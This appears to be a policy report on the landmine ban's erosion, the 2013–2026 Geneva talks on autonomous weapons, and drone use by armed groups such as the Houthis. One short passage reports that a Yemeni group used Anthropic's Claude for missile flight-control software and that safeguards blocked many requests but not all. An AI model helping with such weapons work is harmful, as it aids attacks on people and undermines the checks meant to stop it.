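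Government use of mines fell and then rose again. About a dozen governments were laying mines around 2000, and between one and three in most years of the 2010s. *Landmine Monitor 2026* found new use by Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). It also noted evidence that American aircraft had scattered mines in Iran, but the passage quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* is about anti-vehicle mines, which the convention does not ban. Armed groups laid mines in at least a dozen countries besides Myanmar. Ten of those countries are members of the convention, and their governments have kept mines out of their own arsenals but have not been able to stop armed groups from laying them.

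Casualty counts are a poorer guide to the convention's effect. Aid organisations in the 1990s often put casualties at 26,000 a year, but this was a rough guess. The recorded total fell below 3,500 in 2013, rose above 8,000 in 2016 as several wars intensified, and was 6,929 in 2025. These counts include casualties from shells and bombs that failed to explode when fired, which the convention does not cover.

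Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the 2025 toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. These explain some of the deaths but little of the increase. The total rose by 650 from the count published for 2024, and Syria accounts for 587 of those, largely because refugees returned to land that the civil war had left full of explosives. Myanmar's count fell from 2,029 to 1,891, although some press reports also attribute the rise to that country.

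The types of mine in use are changing too. Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* reports 1,530 casualties from improvised mines, more than from any other type. The convention also bans improvised mines that a victim can set off, but armed groups assemble them locally, so closing factories and ending exports do little to reduce the supply.

### Stigma and the states outside

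Some of the restraint spread to countries that never signed the landmine treaty. Researchers estimated that these countries held about 160 million anti-personnel mines in 1999 and now put the figure below 50 million. Much of that drop comes from a lower official figure for China, so part of it may reflect a corrected count rather than destroyed mines. The United States has not made anti-personnel mines since the 1990s.

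Supporters of the ban explain this by stigma, meaning that a weapon becomes so disreputable that even a government with a legal right to use it faces consequences for doing so. Under a total ban, campaigners can name anyone who lays a mine without arguing over whether a particular minefield was permissible. Allies that have joined may refuse to take part in operations that involve mines, and commanders then plan without mines. By 2025 the United States was the only NATO member that had never joined the convention, which gave American planners a practical reason to avoid mines as well as a moral one.

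The evidence for this is suggestive. In December 2024, 173 states voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution in support of the convention, more than belonged to it, and only Russia voted against. But a vote in favour did not require a state to change its policy, and Singapore cast one while arguing that a blanket ban might be counterproductive. American conduct is stronger evidence because it involved giving something up. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in October 1992, five years before the convention existed, so the convention did not cause that decision, although the same public revulsion lay behind both. The policy lasted more than thirty years, until Ukraine needed mines. The Trump administration then reversed other limits on their use in 2025.

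Stigma seems to discourage a government from using banned weapons when it has alternatives and cares about its reputation. It did little to restrain Syria's government, which kept carrying out chemical attacks while denying them, or Islamic State, which publicised its own atrocities.

### How armed groups can join the ban

Only states can join the Ottawa Convention. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation founded in 2000, has a parallel agreement for armed groups, the Deed of Commitment. A group's leaders sign it with Geneva Call, and the government of the canton of Geneva keeps the document. The group promises never to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. It also agrees to help with clearance and to accept monitoring, including visits. Signing gives the group no legal status. More than 50 groups have signed.

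Groups sign because mines kill their own supporters and fighters, and because many hope to govern one day and want foreign governments to take them seriously. A signature can also influence the government a group is fighting. When the Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed in 2001, it weakened the Sudanese government's reason for keeping its own mines, and Sudan ratified the Ottawa Convention two years later.

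Some signatories have kept their promises. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines by 2019. In 2009 Geneva Call sent a team to the Philippines after the army accused the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, another signatory, of laying mines, but the team could not establish conclusively who had laid them. Geneva Call needs a group's cooperation to investigate, and its main sanction is publicity.

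The groups that sign the deed are also those most likely to want a good reputation, so their record, like that of states in the nuclear treaty, partly reflects who chose to join. A group that wants to frighten civilians gains little from signing. Other groups give up little by signing, and their local commanders get a clear order they might not otherwise have had.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

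Five neighbours of Russia were the first states to leave the Ottawa Convention. The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal in March 2025, arguing that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed in April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a changing threat. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland.

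Before their governments decided to withdraw from the landmine treaty, the armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had cast doubt on the case for leaving. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that his forces had better weapons, and that mines were ineffective against heavily armed units and had to be watched constantly. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. The Finnish forces had reached a similar view in 2022. The governments may have had newer assessments, though Finland did not publish its review. They may also have wanted to show resolve publicly. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and criticized the withdrawals.

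UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the withdrawals could weaken the protection of civilians. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross rejected the idea that any mine is "safe", and a group of African states warned that departures would undermine confidence in the convention. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines presented a petition with more than 80,000 signatures. None of the five governments reversed its decision to withdraw.

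Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Those mines would equal more than a quarter of the number that members of the landmine convention have destroyed since it began. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, which would revive a trade that had nearly disappeared. Lebanon joined the convention in the same period, during a conflict, and the convention still has 162 members.

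Ukraine could not legally follow its neighbours, because the convention does not allow a member to withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention until the war ended. Its government argued that Ukraine had joined because it relied on the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994, and that the invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The campaigners reply that the convention forbids mines "under any circumstances" and does not provide for suspension. They seem to have the better legal argument. But Russian forces have used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, and it is hard to persuade a country to give up a weapon that its invader uses freely.

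### Why the two bans fared differently

The two treaties differ most obviously in inspection. When Thailand accused Cambodia in July 2025 of laying new mines on their border, no inspectors went to check, although both countries belong to the landmine treaty. Thailand had to send its questions through the UN Secretary-General, Cambodia denied the charge, and the best independent evidence came from a British expert who examined photographs for Reuters. Under the chemical weapons ban, the OPCW could test samples and trace attacks in Syria to the Syrian air force. Neither procedure forced an offender to stop. Inspection probably helped more by making chemical disarmament possible in the first place, because the United States and Russia would hardly have destroyed their last stocks without a way to check on each other. A hidden store of mines is less dangerous to a rival than a hidden store of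 chemical weapons, so states could give up mines with less assurance that others had done the same.

Military value mattered too. Modern soldiers have masks and suits, gas drifts with the wind, and the great powers have more effective weapons. But a weapon's value depends on who is using it and against whom. Syria's government found gas useful against people in cellars who had no masks. Mines are most useful to a defender with a long border and a larger enemy, so they are worth more to Finland than to Canada.

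All the major powers belong to the chemical weapons convention, which gave it inspectors, money and meaningful trade restrictions but did not make them obey it. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, and Russia used its UN Security Council veto to protect Syria. The landmine ban began without major powers such as Russia and the United States, and still ended most production and trade. But it had no powerful member to defend it when Russia laid mines across Ukraine and the United States responded by sending Ukraine mines.

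Russia's invasion of Ukraine led five states to leave the landmine ban, but no state left the chemical convention because of Syria's chemical attacks. Syria directly threatened few members, and those few had no use for chemical weapons in response. Finland and Poland border Russia, a much stronger state, and their governments concluded that they might need mines. An outsider's violations seem most likely to make members leave a ban when they fear that outsider and believe the banned weapon would help them resist it.

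## Talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013 in a forum that takes decisions only by consensus, so Russia and the United States can block one there. They could not stop other states from writing the landmine treaty, which neither country has joined.

The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its rules on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers are in separate protocols, and each party chooses which to accept. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol or even a meeting's agenda by objecting.

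The rule does not always lead to deadlock. In 1995 the parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had put such weapons into general use. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban, but blinding lasers were worth far less to them than autonomous weapons are, and they could keep the lasers they used for aiming and measuring distance.

### From informal meetings to a draft

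The parties first agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held three such meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

At the five-yearly Review Conference in 2021, many states wanted to move towards a treaty. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked them. The experts instead got a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 10*, Acheson (2022) called their next report "hollowed out", although most delegations had supported a fuller draft. Acheson works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for disarmament.

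Under a new mandate in 2023, the group had to write elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same text. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted it and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings in three years. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

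### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would ban those that humans cannot meaningfully control and those that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position, calling for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly.

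A weapon is unpredictable here if its users can't tell what it will attack, for example because its software keeps learning after launch. The second ban is based partly on the law that soldiers must not attack an enemy who is surrendering or badly wounded, since a machine might fail to recognise either. Many supporters also think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill a person.

For the remaining weapons, the Red Cross has proposed limits on the kinds of target, on how long and over what area a weapon may operate, and on its use near civilians. A human would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles could meet these conditions. A drone programmed to search for tanks might also remain legal, even though it would kill their crews, but the same model would be illegal if it were programmed to search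 for the infantry walking beside the tanks.

### What the experts agreed

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. It contains the first definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system that all the parties have accepted: "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening.

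The legal scholar Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), doubts that the definition settles much. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. This excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording dropped that condition. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it, and a third system fire, and the combination can change between attacks. Sari points out that a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. Rivals need a clear rule if they are to keep an agreement, and this definition leaves much open to dispute.

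A week later, In den Bosch summarised the other elements, as recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons. Complying with it requires control and human judgement. States should take measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and users should be able to understand its likely effects. The elements also include measures on responsibility and accountability.

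Human Rights Watch adds that the report restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Using such a system would already be illegal, so the restriction clarifies the law more than it extends it. A ban on all autonomous weapons that target people would be a new limit, but neither In den Bosch nor Human Rights Watch lists such a ban among the agreed elements.

Russia, the United States and some other states also insisted on cuts. The final report no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to humanitarian law instead of all international law. Humanitarian law mainly covers armed conflict, so it would be less useful if police used such weapons. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but it still wanted to use the report as the basis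 for a treaty.

### The November conference

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency. About 100 states supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The seven-state proposal failed because the conference did not reach consensus.

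On the first day, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced delegates into informal sessions. The Red Cross and campaigners wanted negotiations to last one year. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that the United States proposed five years and that France tried to win support for a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

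*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Magnus Løvold works for the Lex International Fund and wants a treaty, so he is not neutral. By his account, the majority first gave up the word "protocol", which would have implied a binding text. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the text said only that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to "negotiate", according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express (2026). Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, and does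 not mention Israel.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group. In 2027 and 2028 the group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster. The parties would then have to adopt it by consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block it.

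Switzerland called this "a significant step forward", in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In 2021 the experts were told to "elaborate" only "possible measures". They must now elaborate an instrument, which is a small advance for five years of work.

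Supporters have much larger numbers in the UN General Assembly. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. All 193 UN members can take part in the committee, and it decides by majority vote, so no state has a veto. But the resolution is not binding, and some of the 163 might not sign a strict treaty.

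### The case against a treaty

Russia says existing law is enough. At the September meeting, its delegate saw no convincing argument for more restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States asked for more work on how existing rules apply. India warned against "stigmatization" of new technologies and noted that states face different security conditions.

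The Red Cross replies that the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes the rules that protect civilians difficult to follow. Austria fears that without agreed rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. These replies seem stronger than Russia's argument. Humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it does not specify how long a drone may search for a target before a human has to look again. General rules already covered mines and blinding lasers, but states still found it useful to write specific ones.

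Another objection, which Dodge and Hochberg raise against AI treaties in general, is that only law-abiding states would comply. This objection is weak against a ban on weapons that nobody can control, since commanders rarely want a weapon that might attack their own troops. It is much stronger against a ban on weapons that target people, because software that can finish an attack alone is very useful when jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. If a country facing Russian infantry joined such a ban, it would give up a weapon that Russia kept. Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty for a similar reason, and they would probably hesitate to join this one.

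Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly argued that states should negotiate before these weapons "become entrenched in military practice". That is a good reason to start early, because armies resist giving up equipment they have bought and trained with. But a government would still have to decide what to do about a neighbour that refuses to sign.

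### Checking who made the decision

The objection about verification is the hardest to answer. The US Department of Defense distinguishes three kinds of weapon, according to *Taming the Terminator* (Chang, 2025). In the first, a human authorises each attack; in the second, the weapon attacks by itself but a human can override it; in the third, it operates with full autonomy once activated. A software setting could move the same drone from one category to another, so inspecting the drone would reveal little about which category it was in.

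A treaty could instead require states to keep evidence of human decisions. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such a scheme in 2013. Whenever an operator authorised an attack, the system would record what the operator saw and ordered. The state would give an international body only a short digital fingerprint calculated from the record, so that military secrets stayed with the state unless inspectors had a reason to ask for them. If somebody later questioned an attack, inspectors could ask for the full record and compare it with the fingerprint, which would no longer match if anybody had altered the record.

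Such a record would help a government prove its compliance, but a government that wanted to cheat could leave out an autonomous attack or deny that the drone was its own. The record would also show that an operator pressed a button, but not whether the operator had thought about the target. Examiners may find target-recognition software on a wrecked or captured drone, which would show what the drone could do, but often not who made the decision in a particular attack.

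So rivals could not rely on verification to enforce a limit on how each uses autonomy in battle. This matters less for rules that states would follow without proof that others were complying, as many did with landmines. A ban on transfers is easier to check than a limit on autonomy, because investigators can often trace a captured weapon or its parts to a manufacturer.

### What a treaty could do about armed groups

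Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could find them increasingly easy to get. A treaty could reduce the supply by banning transfers. The protocol on blinding lasers already forbids its members to transfer such weapons to any state or non-state entity, and the 1996 rules on mines allow transfers only to states and their authorised agencies. Similar wording would stop members from arming their proxies with finished autonomous weapons. It would not stop a group from fitting downloaded software to a commercial drone, and it would not bind Iran, which supplies drones to armed groups and does not belong to the convention.

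Members could also make it a crime to build, hold or sell prohibited weapons, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for poison gas. But cameras, drones and image-recognition software, unlike sarin, have many civilian uses, so prosecutors would have to show that someone had combined them into a weapon. Such laws would do little in territory that an armed group controls. Stigma would probably restrain only the groups that want foreign recognition, as with mines.

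These measures would make it somewhat harder for armed groups to obtain the more capable weapons, and members could adopt them whether or not Russia and the United States joined. A treaty would therefore have some use even without the military powers. It would do less on the battlefield, because it would not bind Russia or the United States if they rejected it. A ban on autonomous weapons should not be expected to influence American conduct as much as the landmine ban did, because the military value of the technology is still rising.

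### Three ways forward

Governments could settle for voluntary declarations. The best-known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. These states pledge to review the legality of new systems, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. Chang also favours non-binding technical standards, combined with bans on a few especially dangerous uses such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons.

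Such a text can be useful without legal force, as the informal regime on missile exports suggests. The declaration's advantage is that the United States wrote it and could accept it quickly. But Russia and China have not endorsed it, and it does not ban any weapon or provide for inspections. It covers how states should handle their own systems, so it does little to prevent armed groups from acquiring such systems.

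Waiting for consensus in Geneva keeps all the main military powers in the same talks. South Korea and India warned in September that separate processes would fragment the rules. So did South Africa, even though it wants a treaty. The talks have produced a shared definition and may produce useful detail on human control. But Russia has told the other parties that it sees no need for new prohibitions, and nothing in the new mandate gives it a reason to change its position by 2028.

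The third possibility is to negotiate without the consensus rule, either in a separate conference, as with landmines, or in the General Assembly, which Stop Killer Robots has suggested. The Arms Trade Treaty is an encouraging precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and the General Assembly adopted it by majority vote a few days later. China joined in 2020, but Russia has stayed outside and the United States never ratified it. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is less encouraging, because no nuclear-armed state has joined.

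States that mainly want transfer bans and national criminal laws seem better off negotiating outside the convention, since those measures do not depend on Russian or American consent. They could still attend the Geneva talks. But the roughly 100 states that supported binding rules in November might not all join them, and the countries most afraid of Russia may be among the first to decline.

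## Drones with automated targeting in the hands of armed groups

Armed groups have carried out many hundreds of drone attacks, but nobody seems to have independently confirmed one in which the drone chose its own target. A treaty banning transfers of autonomous weapons to such groups would therefore come before most of the transfers it was meant to prevent.

Ordinary drones are spreading quickly. ACLED, a research organisation that records political violence around the world, reports in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 armed groups used drones in at least one attack over the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. The total includes gangs and drug cartels. A group needs only one drone attack to be counted, so the total is a poor guide to how many drones each group has.

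### Who or what steers the drone

Most of these drones are flown remotely by a pilot who watches video from the drone and decides when to strike. Such attacks can multiply quickly, as they did in Colombia between 2024 and 2025. The Guardian reports that ACLED's count of drone attacks there rose from 38 to 149, and the defence ministry's from 61 to 333. By comparison, Tran's *Leveling the Battlefield* cites 440 documented cases of armed drone use by non-state actors between 2016 and 2020.

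Other drones fly a pre-set route to coordinates entered before launch. The Houthis, the movement that controls north-western Yemen, use long-range drones of this kind against fixed targets such as airports. A human has chosen the target, so these drones are not autonomous weapons, even if nobody can call them back.

A drone that finds or tracks a target by itself needs a sensor and software to interpret what the sensor detects. Armies already have such drones. The National Interest's *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI* describes Ukrainian drones whose software completes the attack after a pilot selects the target and the radio link is cut.

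The best-known claim of a fully autonomous attack comes from Libya, where a UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* notes that it is unclear whether the drones were using their autonomous mode. The article also attributes the drones to General Khalifa Haftar's forces, whereas the UN panel described his forces as the targets. Haftar's opponents were fighting for the internationally recognised government with Turkish support, so the case is better evidence of what a state can do by arming an ally than of what an independent armed group can do.

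Evidence from the Sahel suggests that armed groups there use human pilots. In March 2026 the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in northern Mali, attacked an army camp at Gao with about 25 drones. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, report that 18 pilots flew them. Press reports called the attack a swarm, though in stricter military usage that term means drones that coordinate with one another. Lyammouri and Milnes also describe footage of FLA pilots "adjusting the lock" on a moving target. This might mean software was holding the aim, but they treat it as a sign of the pilots' skill.

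The closest thing armed groups have to an autonomous weapon may be the Iranian Type 358, a missile designed to circle an area until its heat sensor detects an aircraft. The Houthis have used it to shoot down as many as 25 American Reaper drones, according to *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, a study by the US think tank The Century Foundation. The missile works without modern AI, and the Houthis got it from a state.

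The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, because investigators often can't tell, even from a wreck, whether a person or software decided to attack. Many civilian camera drones can follow a person or car for filming, so some armed groups probably own tracking software, whether or not they have used it in an attack.

### An AI model as a weapons engineer

In September 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that a group in northern Yemen had used its AI model, Claude, in three weapons programmes. Yeni Şafak's *Husilerin yeni silahı*, a Turkish newspaper article that relies partly on the Daily Mail, lists a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,400 kilometres, and a version of a missile with a hypersonic glide vehicle. The group, thought to be the Houthis, used Claude for flight-control software work that human engineers would otherwise have done.

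The group described in *Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons* (Harisi, 2026) had less success than the headline suggests. It test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and Anthropic found no evidence of a weapon ready for use. The company said its safeguards blocked a large share of the requests, but not all. These are Anthropic's findings about its own product, and outsiders can't easily check them.

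The group had also built a simulation tool that runs without Claude. Closing its accounts would stop further help from Claude, but the group would keep the tool and what its engineers had learned.

### The Houthis and their patron

In 2014 the Houthis' most advanced weapons were anti-tank missiles. Since then they have launched more than 1,800 missile and drone strikes, by the Century Foundation's conservative count, and some of their drones have reached targets 2,600 kilometres away.

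The Houthis kept this ability through months of American and Israeli bombing, according to the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025). The panel verified at least 25 attacks on merchant ships after September 2024. It had no arms expert when it wrote the report, and 63 per cent of its letters to governments and companies went unanswered, so it could add little on where the weapons came from. In July 2026 the Houthis hit a Saudi tanker after a pause in their attacks on shipping. They said they had used missiles and drones (Ali, *Why did the Houthis break their maritime silence to target Saudi oil?*, 2026).

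The best evidence on missile and drone parts comes from seized cargoes. Conflict Armament Research sends investigators to trace weapons found in war zones. Its *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* draws on more than 800 missile and drone components recovered in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026) reports that only 5 per cent of these components were made in Iran and the rest came from 16 other countries and territories.

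The labels show that Iran organised the supply. The parts arrived as kits, with codes marking which weapon each belonged to, and the missiles had their Iranian names rather than the ones the Houthis use. The 5 per cent figure measures only where the parts were made, and Iran buys foreign components for its own weapons too.

A Century Foundation database covers more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures. Iran was the origin of 37.5 per cent of the items seized between 2015 and 2018, but 21 per cent of those seized from 2021 to 2025, when China's share was 35 per cent. These figures can't be compared directly with the 5 per cent, because the database also includes complete weapons and raw materials. They do show the Houthis moving from smuggling in complete weapons to assembling them locally. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80 per cent of the items seized were for making weapons.

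Every major Houthi missile and aerial drone has an Iranian counterpart, and the group still depends on Iran for missile guidance systems and motors. Iran's help may also be reaching other groups. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports that two Somali groups, al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State, are working with the Houthis to develop drones.

Sudan's Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army since 2023, also seem to rely on foreign backing. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites ACLED's finding that the group gets drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming it. Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, but that figure covers both sides, and the army has suppliers in Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt.

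### Groups that buy on the civilian market

The armed groups of the Sahel have no comparable patron, according to Lyammouri and Milnes. The two researchers studied 245 drone incidents in the Sahel and around Lake Chad between September 2023 and July 2026, about seven a month. The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM carried out the first, when it dropped improvised bombs on a militia camp in central Mali. It still carries out the most.

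Other counts are lower. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks across Africa in 2025. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) attributes more than 100 cases in three years to JNIM, and cites 16 incidents involving Islamic State's West African branch, six of which were only surveillance. Researchers who include surveillance flights or accept a group's own videos as evidence will count more incidents.

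Small racing-style drones like those the FLA flies cost several hundred dollars each. A buyer does not need a smuggling network, and sellers have little reason to be suspicious. Even the Houthis, who are supplied by Iran, also use this market. The Sana'a Center's *New Technologies in Houthi Drones* lists camera drones from the Chinese company DJI among goods seized by Yemeni forces.

### Why existing controls reach so little

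The main international arrangement on drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members, who agree on a list of controlled items and apply it through their own export laws. The strictest rules cover missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, which members should hardly ever export. A second tier includes drones that can fly that far with a lighter load, and members decide on those exports case by case.

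Tran mentions a $5,000 drone, of a type that cartels use, that can carry about 16 kilograms. That is roughly 3 per cent of the weight in the regime's strictest rule, and small drones fly far less than the rule's 300 kilometres. These limits made sense for nuclear missiles, but an armed group can kill soldiers with a far smaller load.

The Houthis' long-range drones fall within the second tier, but Iran is not a member of the regime. China is not a member either, although it says it follows similar guidelines. The members have also been relaxing their rules. In 2020 the United States decided to treat some large, slower drones as second-tier items so that American companies could sell more of them.

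Another informal arrangement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers some smaller drones, including those that can fly for an hour or more beyond the operator's sight. China is outside that one too, and most of the world's civilian drones are Chinese. Drones below these limits are built from motors, cameras and circuit boards that factories also make for farming, filming and toys, so customs officers can't treat every shipment of such parts as a weapon.

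Software is even harder to control. Image-recognition programs are free to download, and export laws generally exempt software that is already public. Controls on data-centre chips don't help much either, because the software in a drone can run on a small, cheap processor.

### What governments and companies have tried

The UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis in 2015. Western governments have added sanctions, and navies have searched ships. The Century Foundation calls these policies ineffective, because whenever authorities close one route, the Houthis and their Iranian partners send goods by another. In June 2025 Yemeni forces stopped a boat carrying 750 tonnes of weapons, parts and chemicals. Citing the crew, they said the boat had made the same trip twelve times in the previous eighteen months.

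That judgement may be too harsh on the restrictions themselves. The study also reports that when Saudi Arabia relaxed its limits on shipping to Houthi-held ports in 2023, the Houthis and their backers promptly sent more material through them, so the earlier limits must have been blocking some material. In 2025, after air strikes hit those ports and the US listed the Houthis as a terrorist organisation, many shippers diverted cargo to Aden, which the Yemeni government controls. Officials there intercepted dozens of shipments, one of which filled 44 containers. The UN panel also links the rise in detections to this diversion.

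China began requiring export licences for some drones and parts in September 2023, and it forbids companies from exporting civilian drones they know are for military use. ACLED still recorded roughly four times as many drone attacks in Colombia in 2025 as in 2024. Attacks might have risen faster without the Chinese rules, but nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

Manufacturers can also limit where their drones fly. DJI programmed many of its models to stay out of sensitive areas, and in 2017, when Islamic State was dropping grenades from small drones, the company extended these zones over much of Iraq and Syria. Islamic State's drone attacks later declined, but it was losing its main cities at the time, so it is impossible to tell what effect the zones had. In January 2025 DJI replaced its automatic blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can ignore. Such limits also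 depend on one company's policy and don't affect drones from other makers.

### Where suppliers still matter

The argument for restricting supply anyway is that armed groups cannot yet mass-produce drones themselves. Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones limits the Sahel groups more than a shortage of skill does. They estimate that the Gao attack took about 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones. The estimate is rough because it adapts Ukrainian data to African conditions, but the scale is clearly far smaller than that of Ukraine, which made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. Matching even a small part of that output would take an industry or a state sponsor.

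Automated targeting would weaken this constraint, because a group that could rely on software would need fewer trained pilots and would lose fewer drones while training them. It would still need drones for its attacks.

Drone range depends even more clearly on suppliers. The Houthis can hit Israel, while the Sahel groups mostly attack nearby army posts. This is partly because the Houthis govern a large population, collect taxes and hold ports. But they had most of those advantages by 2015 and still relied on Iranian designs a decade later. They have been trying to extend their drones' range with hydrogen fuel, and Conflict Armament Research's *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* suggests that cost, safety and technical barriers may prevent other groups from copying them.

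Unreliability would deter most armies from using simple autonomous weapons, but an armed group that wants to terrorise civilians might accept it. The National Interest article on autonomous weapons calls simple ones "almost trivial" to build but notes that rain, fog or a partly hidden target can defeat them. An armed group also has no easy way to test software in all these conditions.

All this favours controls on engines, guidance units and the seekers that steer missiles in their final approach, rather than on every camera and small motor. Few companies make the more specialised parts, and farmers do not need them. The Century Foundation similarly recommends concentrating on chokepoints in Yemen and paying for better local security services, to slow the Houthis and raise their costs if nobody can stop them altogether.

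### Whether defence is the better investment

Critics of supply controls can reply that a government should spend its money on stopping drones when they arrive. Defences work against drones whether they were smuggled, bought or made at home, and they don't depend on Iran or China agreeing to anything.

Evidence from the Sahel supports this argument, largely because the region's armies have so little protection. Lyammouri and Milnes found that counter-drone systems were used in only ten of the 245 incidents. At Gao, a Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12 drones, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage. In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation, integrated defences reduced expected losses by 48 to 89 per cent, depending on the kind of site. Giving soldiers smoke grenades and training in how to use them cut casualties by 17 to 25 per cent, at a fraction of the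 price.

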